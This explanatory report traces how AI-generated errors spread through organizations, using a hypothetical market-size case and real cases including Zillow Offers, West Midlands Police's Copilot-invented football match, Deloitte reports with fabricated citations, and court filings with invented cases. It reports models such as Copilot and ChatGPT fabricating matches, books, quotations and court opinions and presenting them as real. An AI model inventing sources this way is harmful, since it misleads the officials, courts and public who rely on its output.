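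Greenberg calls the amyloid belief a possible information cascade, and the caution seems right. In the managers' meeting, nobody could see anyone else's evidence, whereas the amyloid researchers could have read the critical papers. Some may not have known about them, and others had reasons to leave them out, since funders wanted a strong hypothesis based on published work and journals preferred positive results. The dishwasher company has similar incentives if the head of sales already wants to expand.

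A correct-looking citation can hide that nobody opened the source. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a paper from a later one but cite only the original. Similarly, if the model attributes €480 million to a trade report and the analyst copies the reference, the memo will seem to be based on a report that no one at the company has read.

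### Does the error come back as company knowledge?

The wrong market size may outlast the project it was meant for. Suppose the business case stays on the company's shared drive. A year later, a colleague asks the company's AI assistant for the size of the Polish market. The assistant searches internal documents, answers €480 million, and cites the business case. The colleague then asks a public chatbot, gets €480 million again, and takes it as confirmation, even though the figure in the business case also came from a chatbot.

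Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College call a broader version of this problem *knowledge decay*. Their June 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Four Steps to Protect Organizational Knowledge from AI-Generated Content*, argues that poor AI output can damage the knowledge a company relies on. Staff produce work that looks polished but contains mistakes, colleagues use it, and the errors build up across departments. When this happens "at scale and in sequence", they write in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Your AI Strategy May Be Training Employees to Stop Thinking*, the company's processes begin to deteriorate and people eventually stop trusting them.

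Holweg and Davenport argue that this decay happens, but they didn't measure it. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) notes that they draw on existing evidence and that no controlled study has tested the idea. The article's summary puts the cost at $9 million a year, but that figure is an estimate for a company with 10,000 employees, taken from a separate survey about low-quality AI work sent to colleagues. Respondents estimated the time they had lost, which doesn't show whether their companies' knowledge got worse.

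The idea of knowledge decay also combines several problems that may not occur together. Futurism includes workers who forget their skills and organizations that rely on outdated processes. Loss of trust could even slow the spread of errors. The €480 million figure spreads because people believe the business case, and a colleague who had stopped trusting internal documents would be more likely to look it up. The company would then spend more time checking, and its staff might not use good documents. A useful study would have to measure errors, skills and trust separately.

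There is little direct evidence that AI text is re-entering company knowledge bases and causing errors there, but there is some evidence on how search tools treat AI text once it is there. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2024) found that several search systems tended to rank AI-written versions of a text above human-written versions with the same meaning. If a company's search tool did this, an AI-written memo might appear above the trade report that contradicts it. But the study used public test collections, and results may differ for company files.

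Finding out how often such errors return would require tracing the figures in a company's documents to their original sources, as Greenberg did with the amyloid claim.

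## Why are errors harder to undo once money and plans depend on them?

A wrong figure takes a few minutes to correct until somebody signs a contract based on it. After that, the company has to deal with landlords, employees and partners as well as correct its documents. The people who approved the plan may also defend it, although experiments on this have given mixed results. A popular rule that late corrections cost up to 100 times more than early ones comes from software projects of the 1970s, and a large later study did not find the effect.

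### Unwinding the Polish plan

Suppose the dishwasher company discovers that the Polish market is worth €180 million a year, not €480 million. The later it finds out, the more decisions it has to reopen.

| When the company finds out | Documents to correct | Commitments to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the analyst writes the memo | 0 | 0 |
| After the team memo | 1 | 0 |
| After the business case | 2 | 0 |
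| After the budget | 3 | 0, if nobody has signed anything |
| After the published strategy | 4 | 1: the public sales target |
| Two years later | 4 | 18: the sales target, the warehouse contract, 15 employment contracts and a distributor's lease |

Staff could probably correct all four documents within a week, but they would have to find them first. A search of the shared drive for "480" would find the memo and the business case but miss the budget and the strategy, which contain only the €24 million figure. If the factory had planned its shifts around €24 million of Polish sales, that plan would be wrong too, and the sales team might not know the plan existed.

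The 18 commitments are harder to undo because they involve other people. The company needs the owner's agreement to leave the warehouse early, and it can't cancel the distributor's lease. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price in Parra-Moyano and colleagues' experiment only had to submit a new number to change their forecasts.

### When the company should carry on anyway

Finding the error late can also change which decision is right. Suppose the plan runs for five years, and every €10 of Polish sales brings in €1 of profit before subtracting the company's €6 million budget. At the true market size, sales would be €9 million a year, bringing in €4.5 million over the five years. Anyone who knew this at the start would reject the plan because it would lose €1.5 million.

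Now suppose the company has already spent €4 million when it discovers the error, and could get €1 million of that back by cancelling.

| | Stop now | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | −€4 million | −€4 million |
| Recovered by cancelling | +€1 million | 0 |
| Still to spend | 0 | −€2 million |
| Profit over five years | 0 | +€4.5 million |
| Total | −€3 million | −€1.5 million |

The company should finish the plan, even though it should never have started it. If it could always recover a quarter of its spending, stopping would be the better choice only until it had spent €2 million. The managers would be right to spend another €2 million after learning of the error, though an outsider might call them stubborn.

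### Do people put more money into their own failing plans?

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. The best-known evidence comes from *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive at a company with falling earnings. Some students chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, and the others read that somebody else had chosen. They all then read what happened over the next five years. Half learned that the chosen division had done badly while the other had recovered, and half learned the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

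*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, into their original division after bad results, compared with 46.0%, or about $9.2 million, after good results. The tendency to invest more after bad results was weaker among students who had inherited the decision.

The students had too little information to tell which division would earn more, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that a sensible person could have justified either choice. The result therefore doesn't show that the students made a mistake.

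The effect has also been hard to repeat. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with a total of 365 students, using decisions about advertising or product design instead of research. On average, the students put 54.1% of the new money into their original choice after bad results and about 55.2% after good ones. *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's own scenario, translated into Polish. Participants put more money into whichever product had done well, regardless of who had made the first choice.

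Białek and colleagues left out Staw's step of asking students to explain their first choice in writing. That could matter, since a business case is a long written explanation of a choice. But Armstrong and colleagues kept the step and still found little escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of a record of attempts to repeat published studies, lists one further attempt, with mixed results.

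Reviews of the wider research are more favorable. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Dustin Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people commit further to a failing course of action when they have already spent more money and time on it. Staw's claim, by contrast, concerned personal responsibility. Past spending could keep the budget committee committed to the Polish warehouse even if all its members had joined after the approval.

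Frequent news of results may help people stop. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people increased their commitment at first but stopped after repeated bad news. Monthly Polish sales figures would therefore probably give the company a better chance of stopping than a single review after two years. Another common suggestion is to let someone new decide whether to continue. Dunegan and colleagues tested this in a working organization and found support for it under some conditions.

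### Who has to admit not checking?

Reopening the Polish plan would embarrass several people. The head of sales never asked where the €480 million came from, the finance manager accepted "internal analysis" as a source, and the budget committee approved the result. A manager whose career depends on avoiding failures may benefit from supporting a weak project until it recovers, even if doing so hurts the company.

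People seem to reward persistence. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 429 people read about a chief executive who was 90% of the way through developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others that the executive abandoned it to limit the company's losses. The first group rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence. They also rated the executive slightly higher on ability, but that difference could be due to chance.

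In a second experiment, 602 people could entrust money to a stranger they believed had faced the same choice. They sent 29% more to strangers who had persisted. In the third, 1,589 people made the choice themselves and were no more likely to persist when they knew someone would see their decision. The experiments support the idea that persisting earns trust, but not that people persist to earn it. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that an audience makes no difference.

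The executive in the scenario hadn't done anything wrong before the competitor's launch. The finance manager at the dishwasher company would have to admit to skipping a check. That is probably harder, but these experiments didn't test whether it is.

### Does a late correction cost 100 times as much?

Software engineers have long believed that errors found later cost far more to fix. The engineer Barry Boehm reported the effect in 1976 and made it famous in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), using data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In the large projects, the cost of a fix rose about 100-fold before the customer received the software. It rose much less in small projects.

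In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every later citation for the effect to Boehm's book or related work, but they could not get the original data. One report on NASA projects listed nine sources as studies of what errors cost, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and four of the other entries were fictitious examples. The rule about late errors had itself become a premise, much like the amyloid claim that Greenberg traced. Some other evidence supported the rule, including ratios of more than 100 to 1 that engineers from IBM and Toshiba reported for large projects, again without the data.

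Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time to the minute. In software, the closest thing to a wrong premise is an error in the requirements, which describe what the program should do.

| Where the team fixed an error in the requirements | Median time per error | Time that 10% of errors exceeded |
|---|---|---|
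| Review of the requirements | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Inspection of the design | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Inspection of the code | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Test of the combined parts | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Test of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The study found a significant rise in fix time only for errors made during planning, from a median of 8 minutes in the first review to 24 minutes in a later test, which is a threefold increase and far less than a hundredfold one.

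The study has important limits. Half the projects lasted two months or less, and the median team had six people. All the projects followed the same method, which relies on frequent early reviews and comes from the institute that employed two of the researchers. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, so the study can't show what an error costs once customers depend on the program.

A company can't use either result to estimate how much harder a strategic error becomes to undo over time, because both measure the work of repairing software. That work resembles correcting the four documents in the Polish case, where a modest increase in effort seems plausible, mostly from having to find them. Nothing in the 171 projects resembles a warehouse contract. The company could circulate the wrong market size for two years at little cost and then lose over €1 million by signing that contract.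 Upcoming contracts are therefore a better guide to when to check a figure than its age.

### Zillow's house purchases

From 2018 to November 2021, the US property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes from their owners for cash, renovated them and tried to resell them at a profit. Its purchases depended directly on estimates from a model for pricing houses.

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarizes allegations that an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts at first set Zillow's home offers together. An earlier order in the same case, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), recounts that in February 2021 Zillow also began basing initial offers in some markets on its "Zestimate", the estimate of a home's current value shown on its website. But Zillow's profit depended on the home's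 price several months later. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It had aimed to keep its results per home within plus or minus 2 percentage points.

Reselling a home would show Zillow whether it had paid too much, but it was buying homes much faster than it sold them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), or about three purchases for every sale.

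Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes that it had not yet bought but had presumably already agreed to buy, so it had to keep paying prices that it knew were too high. It also announced that it would cut a quarter of its workforce, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

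The cause is in dispute. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices", and in its shareholder letter the company cited the pandemic and an unprecedented rise in prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also quotes the letter, in which Zillow gave other reasons for closing the business, including how much capital it would need to grow.

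Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, they allege that the algorithm underestimated how fast home prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its purchase targets. They say managers responded with "Project Ketchup", which raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand.

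At the planned sale's average price of about $400,000, a 7% increase is $28,000 and 2 percentage points is $8,000. If the allegation is true, the increases alone could have pushed many homes far outside Zillow's range. But both explanations could be partly right. The model's estimates could have been too low in spring and too high by autumn, when price growth had slowed, and the managers' increases would have made the later error worse. The court has made no finding on this, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027.

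Zillow's explanation also changed. When it paused purchases in October 2021, it blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the homes. Two weeks later, it blamed its forecasts and closed the business (Fortune, 2021). But the case isn't simply one of escalation, because Barton shut the business down 18 months after crediting its progress to "the machines getting smarter" in May 2020. He could see the error in resale prices, while the dishwasher company would have no comparable evidence until it had opened its warehouse.

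### Would outsiders hear about an AI error in a board paper?

Outsiders know about Zillow's pricing errors because its shares trade publicly, its losses were too large to leave out of its results, and investors sued. An error in a board paper or an investment memo can do damage without becoming public in any of these ways. If the dishwasher company discovered the market-size error before signing anything, it would have no loss to report. If it discovered the error two years later, its accounts might show the cost of closing a warehouse, but the company wouldn't have to trace that cost to a chat answer.

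The company would also have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting that nobody had checked the figure could worry its bank and give the distributor grounds for a complaint. A buyer who relied on a wrong AI-written summary when investigating a takeover would have similar reasons, and might also be bound by a confidentiality agreement. Often the company couldn't disclose the AI's part even if it wanted to, because the business case cites only "internal analysis". A count of publicly known cases would therefore miss many of these errors. Public bodies and consulting firms are easier to study because they publish many of their reports, including the footnotes.

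## What happened when AI errors reached public bodies and consulting reports?

In 2025, a British police force planning for a football match relied on an AI search result about an earlier match that never took place. That year, official reports in Australia, Canada and Norway cited studies that did not exist. People outside these organizations exposed the errors, mostly after publication. It is harder to tell whether the errors changed any decisions, and some accounts of the police case get this wrong.

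### The match that never took place

The English club Aston Villa was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. Serious disorder had surrounded Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, and the police expected protests over the war in Gaza. Birmingham City Council convened a safety advisory group made up of the council, the police and others. On October 16, the group advised that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.

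Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, examined how West Midlands Police had made its case to a safety advisory group. Sir Andy Cooke was then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, and his letter to the home secretary drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. In a written report that the group considered on October 24, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham on November 9, 2023. West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos in London that day. An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

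The force's chief constable, Guildford (2026), described the route in a letter to members of parliament. British police split the command of a large operation into three levels. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run one part, such as intelligence.

| Date in 2025 | Where the match appeared | Who could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
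| September 5 | A Copilot search by the intelligence manager, who emailed the results to the silver commander that day | The intelligence manager, by looking up either club's past results |
| Not stated | The silver commander's plan | The silver commander, by asking where the match came from |
| September 17 | The intelligence manager's briefing to the first gold meeting | Anyone at the meeting, by asking the intelligence manager for the source |
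| October 24 | The written report to the advisory group | The intelligence bronze commander, if the force had involved them, or a member of the group |

The match was therefore in the force's planning for seven weeks before it reached anyone outside the force. Looking up West Ham's results at any point would have taken about a minute.

The force may also have had a warning. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, Guildford told MPs that an officer had searched football intelligence systems and found nothing before turning to Google. A match missing from those systems should have been checked further, but Copilot had supplied an opponent, a competition and an exact date, which made the answer look as though it came from a record.

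At the last handoff, the force skipped a check it already had. Cooke found that some of the report's material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing it. The chair of the advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force sent a longer document than it had ever given the group, and nobody had validated all of it.

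The force commissioned the UK Football Policing Unit, an outside body, to review its intelligence. That review is dated October 21, two days before the written report, so it could not have caught errors the force added at the end.

### Did the AI error cause the ban?

The group gave its advice on October 16, eight days before the October 24 report, so the report could not have been the basis for the decision to ban the fans. The advice followed spoken briefings on October 7 and 16. Cooke judged the first briefing materially accurate, apart from a remark about burning flags, and found from the recordings that the second did not include the invented match. Computing's headline nevertheless described the AI error as "behind" the decision, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, wrote in August 2026 that the October 24 report "underpinned"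 the ban.

The report was instead meant to inform a review of the ban. After heavy public criticism, the group agreed to consider the risk afresh, and the chair said it would rely on the report to do so. The error therefore entered while the group was checking the original decision. A fresh review is normally a good way to catch a bad premise, but this one depended on the same force for its facts. The review may have had little practical effect anyway, because Maccabi had announced on October 20 that it would not take any tickets.

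But the police had known about the supposed match since September. Cooke wrote that the report's inaccuracies would "of course" have been in the commanders' minds when they decided to recommend a ban. That claim seems too strong for this error. The sentence about West Ham describes only a match, with no mention of violence, so it gives a commander little reason to recommend a ban.

The AI search may have had more influence through its claims about Amsterdam. In February, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reported that confidential evidence linked some of the force's key claims about the Amsterdam disorder to a Copilot query. The force had first planned to admit the visiting fans, but its view of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" that changed the plan. The gold commander included some of the AI material in a letter to the chair on October 10, six days before the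 group gave its advice. The letter stated, for example, that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder was organized and aimed at Muslim communities. The MPs did not identify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot.

The force also had reasons unrelated to AI for recommending a ban. It had reliable intelligence about tension in Birmingham, including calls for local people to "arm themselves", and it had spoken to Dutch commanders who said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The force might well have recommended a ban without Copilot. But the AI-generated claims about Amsterdam reached the group's chair in time to make the recommendation firmer, and nobody can rule out that they did.

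### Eight inaccuracies, one of them blamed on AI

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the October 24 report and attributed only the invented match to AI.

| What the police report stated | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
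| 500–600 fans deliberately targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city center |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinian demonstrators |
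| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Unlike the invented match, most of the other statements exaggerate something real or, in the case of the canal, reverse who did it. Most also present Maccabi's fans as the danger. Cooke concluded that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, had affected both the force's recommendation and how strongly it argued for it. If the MPs are right, Copilot may have supplied some of these statements too, but the force had access to official Dutch reports that contradicted several of them.

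People can produce such an error without a model, as they did with the number of Dutch officers. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers. They said they had also mentioned, on a video call with the force, 5,000 officers at an Israel match in Paris. The force's records of the call put the Amsterdam figure at about 2,000, and the gold commander's letter used that number. Two weeks later, the written report gave 5,000. Guildford eventually described the 5,000 to MPs as a "professional assumption".

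Nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch police said. The call wasn't recorded, and the officer on it took notes by hand, typed them into an email eight days later and threw the originals away.

The advisory group was badly placed to find these errors, though it could have found some. The Home Affairs Committee criticized it for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were publicly recorded. On October 9, before the decision, the group's chair had asked for a clearer reason for the ban. The police's replies grew longer and more specific, and the MPs concluded that the requests had given the force a chance to "further harden" its evidence. Asking for more justification produced more claims, much as it did when consultants challenged GPT-4 in the research Walsh described. The group could have tested the police's claims better by asking for the Dutch reports.

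### Four months to find the source

The Sunday Times raised concerns about the report on November 23. It had obtained a copy and asked the Dutch police, who did not recognize parts of the account. On December 1, MPs questioned Guildford about the West Ham match. He told them that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On January 6, he said that the match had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI at all. He had also told the inspectors that the force did not use AI.

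Guildford learned about the Copilot search on January 9 and corrected his evidence three days later. By then, 18 weeks had passed since the search and more than five since MPs had first asked him. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, because nobody had told him. But it found that others in the force knew by January 6, and it criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

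The dishwasher company's business case cited only "internal analysis", so a finance manager would have had little to trace. West Midlands Police had better records. The September 5 email, the silver plan and the person who ran the search were all still available. The force could have traced the match in an afternoon if somebody had asked the intelligence manager and got a truthful answer. According to evidence the MPs saw, the use of Copilot was unauthorized, and at first nobody told the chief constable about it. An employee who has used a forbidden tool has a reason not to mention it in an email, and the record then lacks the one detail that would make a reader suspicious.

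### What changed afterwards

Guildford had left his post by the time the MPs published their report. In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, three serving officers and a staff member. It saw signs that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and that the other two officers may have committed lesser misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The officer who led the work on the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The investigation continues, and it may or may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

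The allegations cover people at nearly every stage of the process, which seems right. If only the person who typed the question were held responsible, a commander could sign the report without asking for sources and face no consequences.

The inspectorate's final report followed in September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists the report's recommendations on AI. The report recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence or risk assessment prepared with AI, and that the national guidance on managing intelligence cover AI. It also recommends that new guidance for advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, tell members to declare where they have used AI tools and have a person verify the output. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

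If the intelligence manager had declared the use of Copilot, those at the gold meeting on September 17 might have been warier of the claim that Maccabi last played at West Ham. But a rule requiring such declarations depends on the honesty of the person with the most to lose, and a complete ban on AI gives that person even more to lose by admitting its use.

Checking only AI material would also have missed many of the inaccuracies. By Cooke's account, seven of the eight had other causes or causes that the inspectors could not establish. Requiring a source for every factual claim in a risk assessment, and requiring someone to open that source, would have covered all eight.

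### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In the police case, the advisory group had no footnotes to check. Consulting reports usually have many, and false footnotes have exposed AI errors in several of these reports.

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Deloitte had reviewed the computer system that automatically penalizes jobseekers who miss appointments or break other conditions of their benefits. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a book to a colleague, the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The title was outside her field, and the book didn't exist. The Associated Press reported that Rudge found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court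 ruling on an earlier automated welfare scheme.

The errors had passed from the writers to Deloitte's reviewers, then to the department that accepted the work, and then to the public. Anyone along the way could have searched a library catalogue for the book. Rudge did not need to at first, because he knew what Crawford worked on.

In early October, the department replaced the report with a corrected version. The invented quotation was gone, the reference list had shrunk from 141 entries to 127, and the report now disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to give up the last installment of its fee. It did not publicly say that the model had caused the errors, although invented books and quotations are typical of such models.

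Deloitte and the department both said the corrections had not changed the findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, pointing out that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular source.

These positions are closer than they sound. If a claim is kept unchanged after its only source turns out not to exist, that source was never the reason for making it, and the claim may have had another basis or none. Deloitte's main findings do seem to have had another basis, because it examined the system itself. It found, for example, that officials could not properly trace the system's rules back to the law, and removing a book from the reference list doesn't affect that finding. The invented quotation is more serious, because a reader assessing whether an automated system follows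 the law might have relied on what a judge had supposedly said. Settling the question would require identifying the evidence for each recommendation, which a corrected reference list doesn't do.

### The health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

A second Deloitte report raised the same question within weeks. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid the firm almost C$1.6 million for a plan to recruit and keep doctors, nurses and other health workers, and released it in May 2025. In November, a local news outlet, The Independent, found at least four citations to nonexistent research in the 526-page report, some of them naming real researchers. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor at Dalhousie University, told the outlet that a paper listed under her name did not exist and that she had worked with only some of its supposed co-authors.

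Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. It said it had not used AI to write the report, only selectively to support a small number of research citations, and that correcting those citations did not change the findings.

This explanation suggests that somebody wrote a statement first and then asked a model for a study to support it. A model asked for support will usually supply some, whereas a researcher who starts from the studies may find that they contradict the statement. Some of the four bad citations supported claims about whether financial incentives for recruiting staff are worth the cost, and the province might spend money based on those claims. It would need to find real studies on the question, which could show that the incentives are worth the cost or that they aren't.

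The plan was the province's second such embarrassment that autumn. In September, the broadcaster CBC had reported that a ten-year education plan for the province, which recommended the ethical use of AI, contained at least 15 citations to sources that nobody could find. One was a reference to a film called *Schoolyard Games* that also appears in a University of Victoria style guide, as a made-up example of how to cite a film. Nobody established that a model had produced these citations, and a person could have copied the film citation by hand.

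### Tromsø's school closures

The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø learned of its problem earlier, while it could still easily change course. In March 2025, it was consulting residents on a plan to close eight schools and reorganize its kindergartens. The broadcaster NRK could not find 11 of the 18 sources cited in the supporting document. One was a book on school quality attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a well-known education professor, who had not written it. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI, apologized and halted the process.

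The errors had passed from the staff who prepared the document to the municipality's managers, and then to the public. Tromsø found them before anyone had voted, closed a building or moved a child. At the dishwasher company, this would be the stage after the business case but before the budget.

False sources on school quality would weaken the proposal's educational argument but not its financial one. A municipality can work out from its own records how many children live near a school and what the building costs to run, but not how pupils will fare after moving to a larger school. Parents are likely to care most about that, and research on school quality is the natural evidence for it. Halting the process was sensible even if the savings were real, because residents could not give an informed opinion on evidence that did not exist.

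### KPMG, PwC and Accenture

In 2026, publications from KPMG, PwC and Accenture came under similar scrutiny. One of those reporting errors sells detection software. Other people can check its findings by looking up the disputed sources, but the company gains more from embarrassing a famous firm than from examining a small consultancy's report or announcing that a report was fine. We therefore can't infer much from these three cases about how often consultants make these errors, or whether large firms make more of them than small ones.

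### Why the public record is skewed

False citations dominate these cases partly because they are easy to find. A reader can search for a title in a few minutes without knowing the subject, and the result is hard to dispute. Unlike a wrong market size, a false citation also often names a real person, such as Crawford, Nordahl or Tomblin Murphy, who can confirm that the work doesn't exist.

Suppose consultants publish 1,000 reports, of which 30 contain a false citation and 150 rest on a wrong assumption. If outsiders notice half of the false citations but only 2% of the wrong assumptions, the public will hear about 15 false citations and three wrong assumptions. False citations will then seem five times as common as wrong assumptions, when they are actually one-fifth as common. These numbers are invented, but any large gap in how easily people notice the two kinds of error would have a similar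 effect.

The West Midlands case shows how much effort it can take to find the errors that are harder to spot. Because the ban had become an international controversy, a newspaper obtained a leaked report, MPs held two hearings and inspectors interviewed the Dutch police. A police risk assessment for an ordinary match would get none of that attention. Even in this case, the public learned of the AI search only because somebody inside the force told the inspectors.

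The record also leaves out errors that were caught early, because newspapers don't report on an analyst who looks up a figure and deletes it. The public cases are almost all errors that got through every check, so they make errors look more likely to spread than they are. They also don't show how many reports people prepared with AI, so nobody can use them to calculate an error rate or compare it with the rate for reports written without AI.

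After the Australian case, journalists had good reason to check the footnotes of other Deloitte reports, so a rise in known cases could reflect more checking rather than more errors. Most consulting reports never reach the public, and few clients have as strong a reason to check the footnotes as an opposing lawyer has in court.

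## What happened when AI errors entered legal work?

Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that AI models invented, and some judges have signed orders relying on those cases. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), false citations passed through two law firms in five days because each firm thought the other had checked them or would check them. By November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court decisions worldwide that involved AI-invented material. Courts have fined and suspended lawyers over such errors, but the database can't show whether these penalties prevent new errors.

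### Why law has the clearest record

Lawyers usually cite earlier court decisions when they argue a point of law, giving a name, volume and page number for each. Anyone with a legal database can quickly check whether a decision exists and contains the quoted words. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check, because a false citation can discredit the whole argument. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how lawyers now look for AI errors in their opponents' filings as well as their own. Judges then publish what went wrong, often with dates, names and sworn statements.

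An opponent can also catch omissions. If a model's research misses a ruling that hurts the client's case, the other side will probably cite it. Nobody has the same incentive to tell the dishwasher company about the Polish distributor. But this protection covers only court filings, not letters of advice to clients.

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers in a suit against an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the lawyers stood by the decisions when the airline's lawyers and the court challenged them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

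### A brief that passed through two firms

Jackie Lacey sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of her family's claim. State Farm withheld some internal documents, saying they were privileged (confidential legal communications). The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as a special master to handle the dispute over them. On April 7, 2025, he asked both sides for another written brief.

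Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. Trent Copeland of Ellis George, the most senior lawyer on the team, was preparing for another trial, so he sent K&L Gates an outline instead of a full draft. He had used Google Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and one from the legal database Westlaw, but didn't tell his colleagues.

An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He checked the cases he found himself, but not the ones from the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, trusted its standards and believed that somebody there had already checked them. The lawyers' sworn statements show what each handoff removed:

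| April 2025 | Handoff | What dropped out | Why the errors stayed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | Copeland emails the outline to K&L Gates | The fact that AI tools had supplied some of the research | K&L Gates trusted Copeland and didn't ask where the cases came from |
| 11th | The associate circulates a draft | The difference between cases he had checked and cases from the outline | A K&L Gates partner commented on the argument without checking each citation |
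| 13th | Ellis George takes the brief back for filing | Any clear responsibility for checking | The partner assumed Ellis George would check, and Copeland assumed somebody already had |
| 14th, about noon | Ellis George files the brief | Any sign that some of the research came from preliminary notes | Copeland's signature now vouched for all of it |
| 14th, about 6 p.m. | The lawyers send a corrected brief | The two errors that had made Wilner suspicious | The K&L Gates partner thought the problem was probably limited to those two |

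K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel until they had completed training, and neither of the two working on the brief had access. But they received the AI research in an email from another firm.

Wilner found the problem by looking up several cases the brief cited. One quotation didn't appear in the decision it supposedly came from, and another decision didn't seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. Two hours later, they sent a version without those two errors, which the associate said had been "inadvertently included". But about half a dozen AI errors remained, including another nonexistent case.

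The correction made the brief more misleading because it removed the evidence that something was wrong with the research. Wilner wasn't satisfied, and the next day he ordered the lawyers to explain under oath how the errors got in. He didn't learn about the AI tools until then. About nine of the 27 citations in the original brief were wrong in some way.

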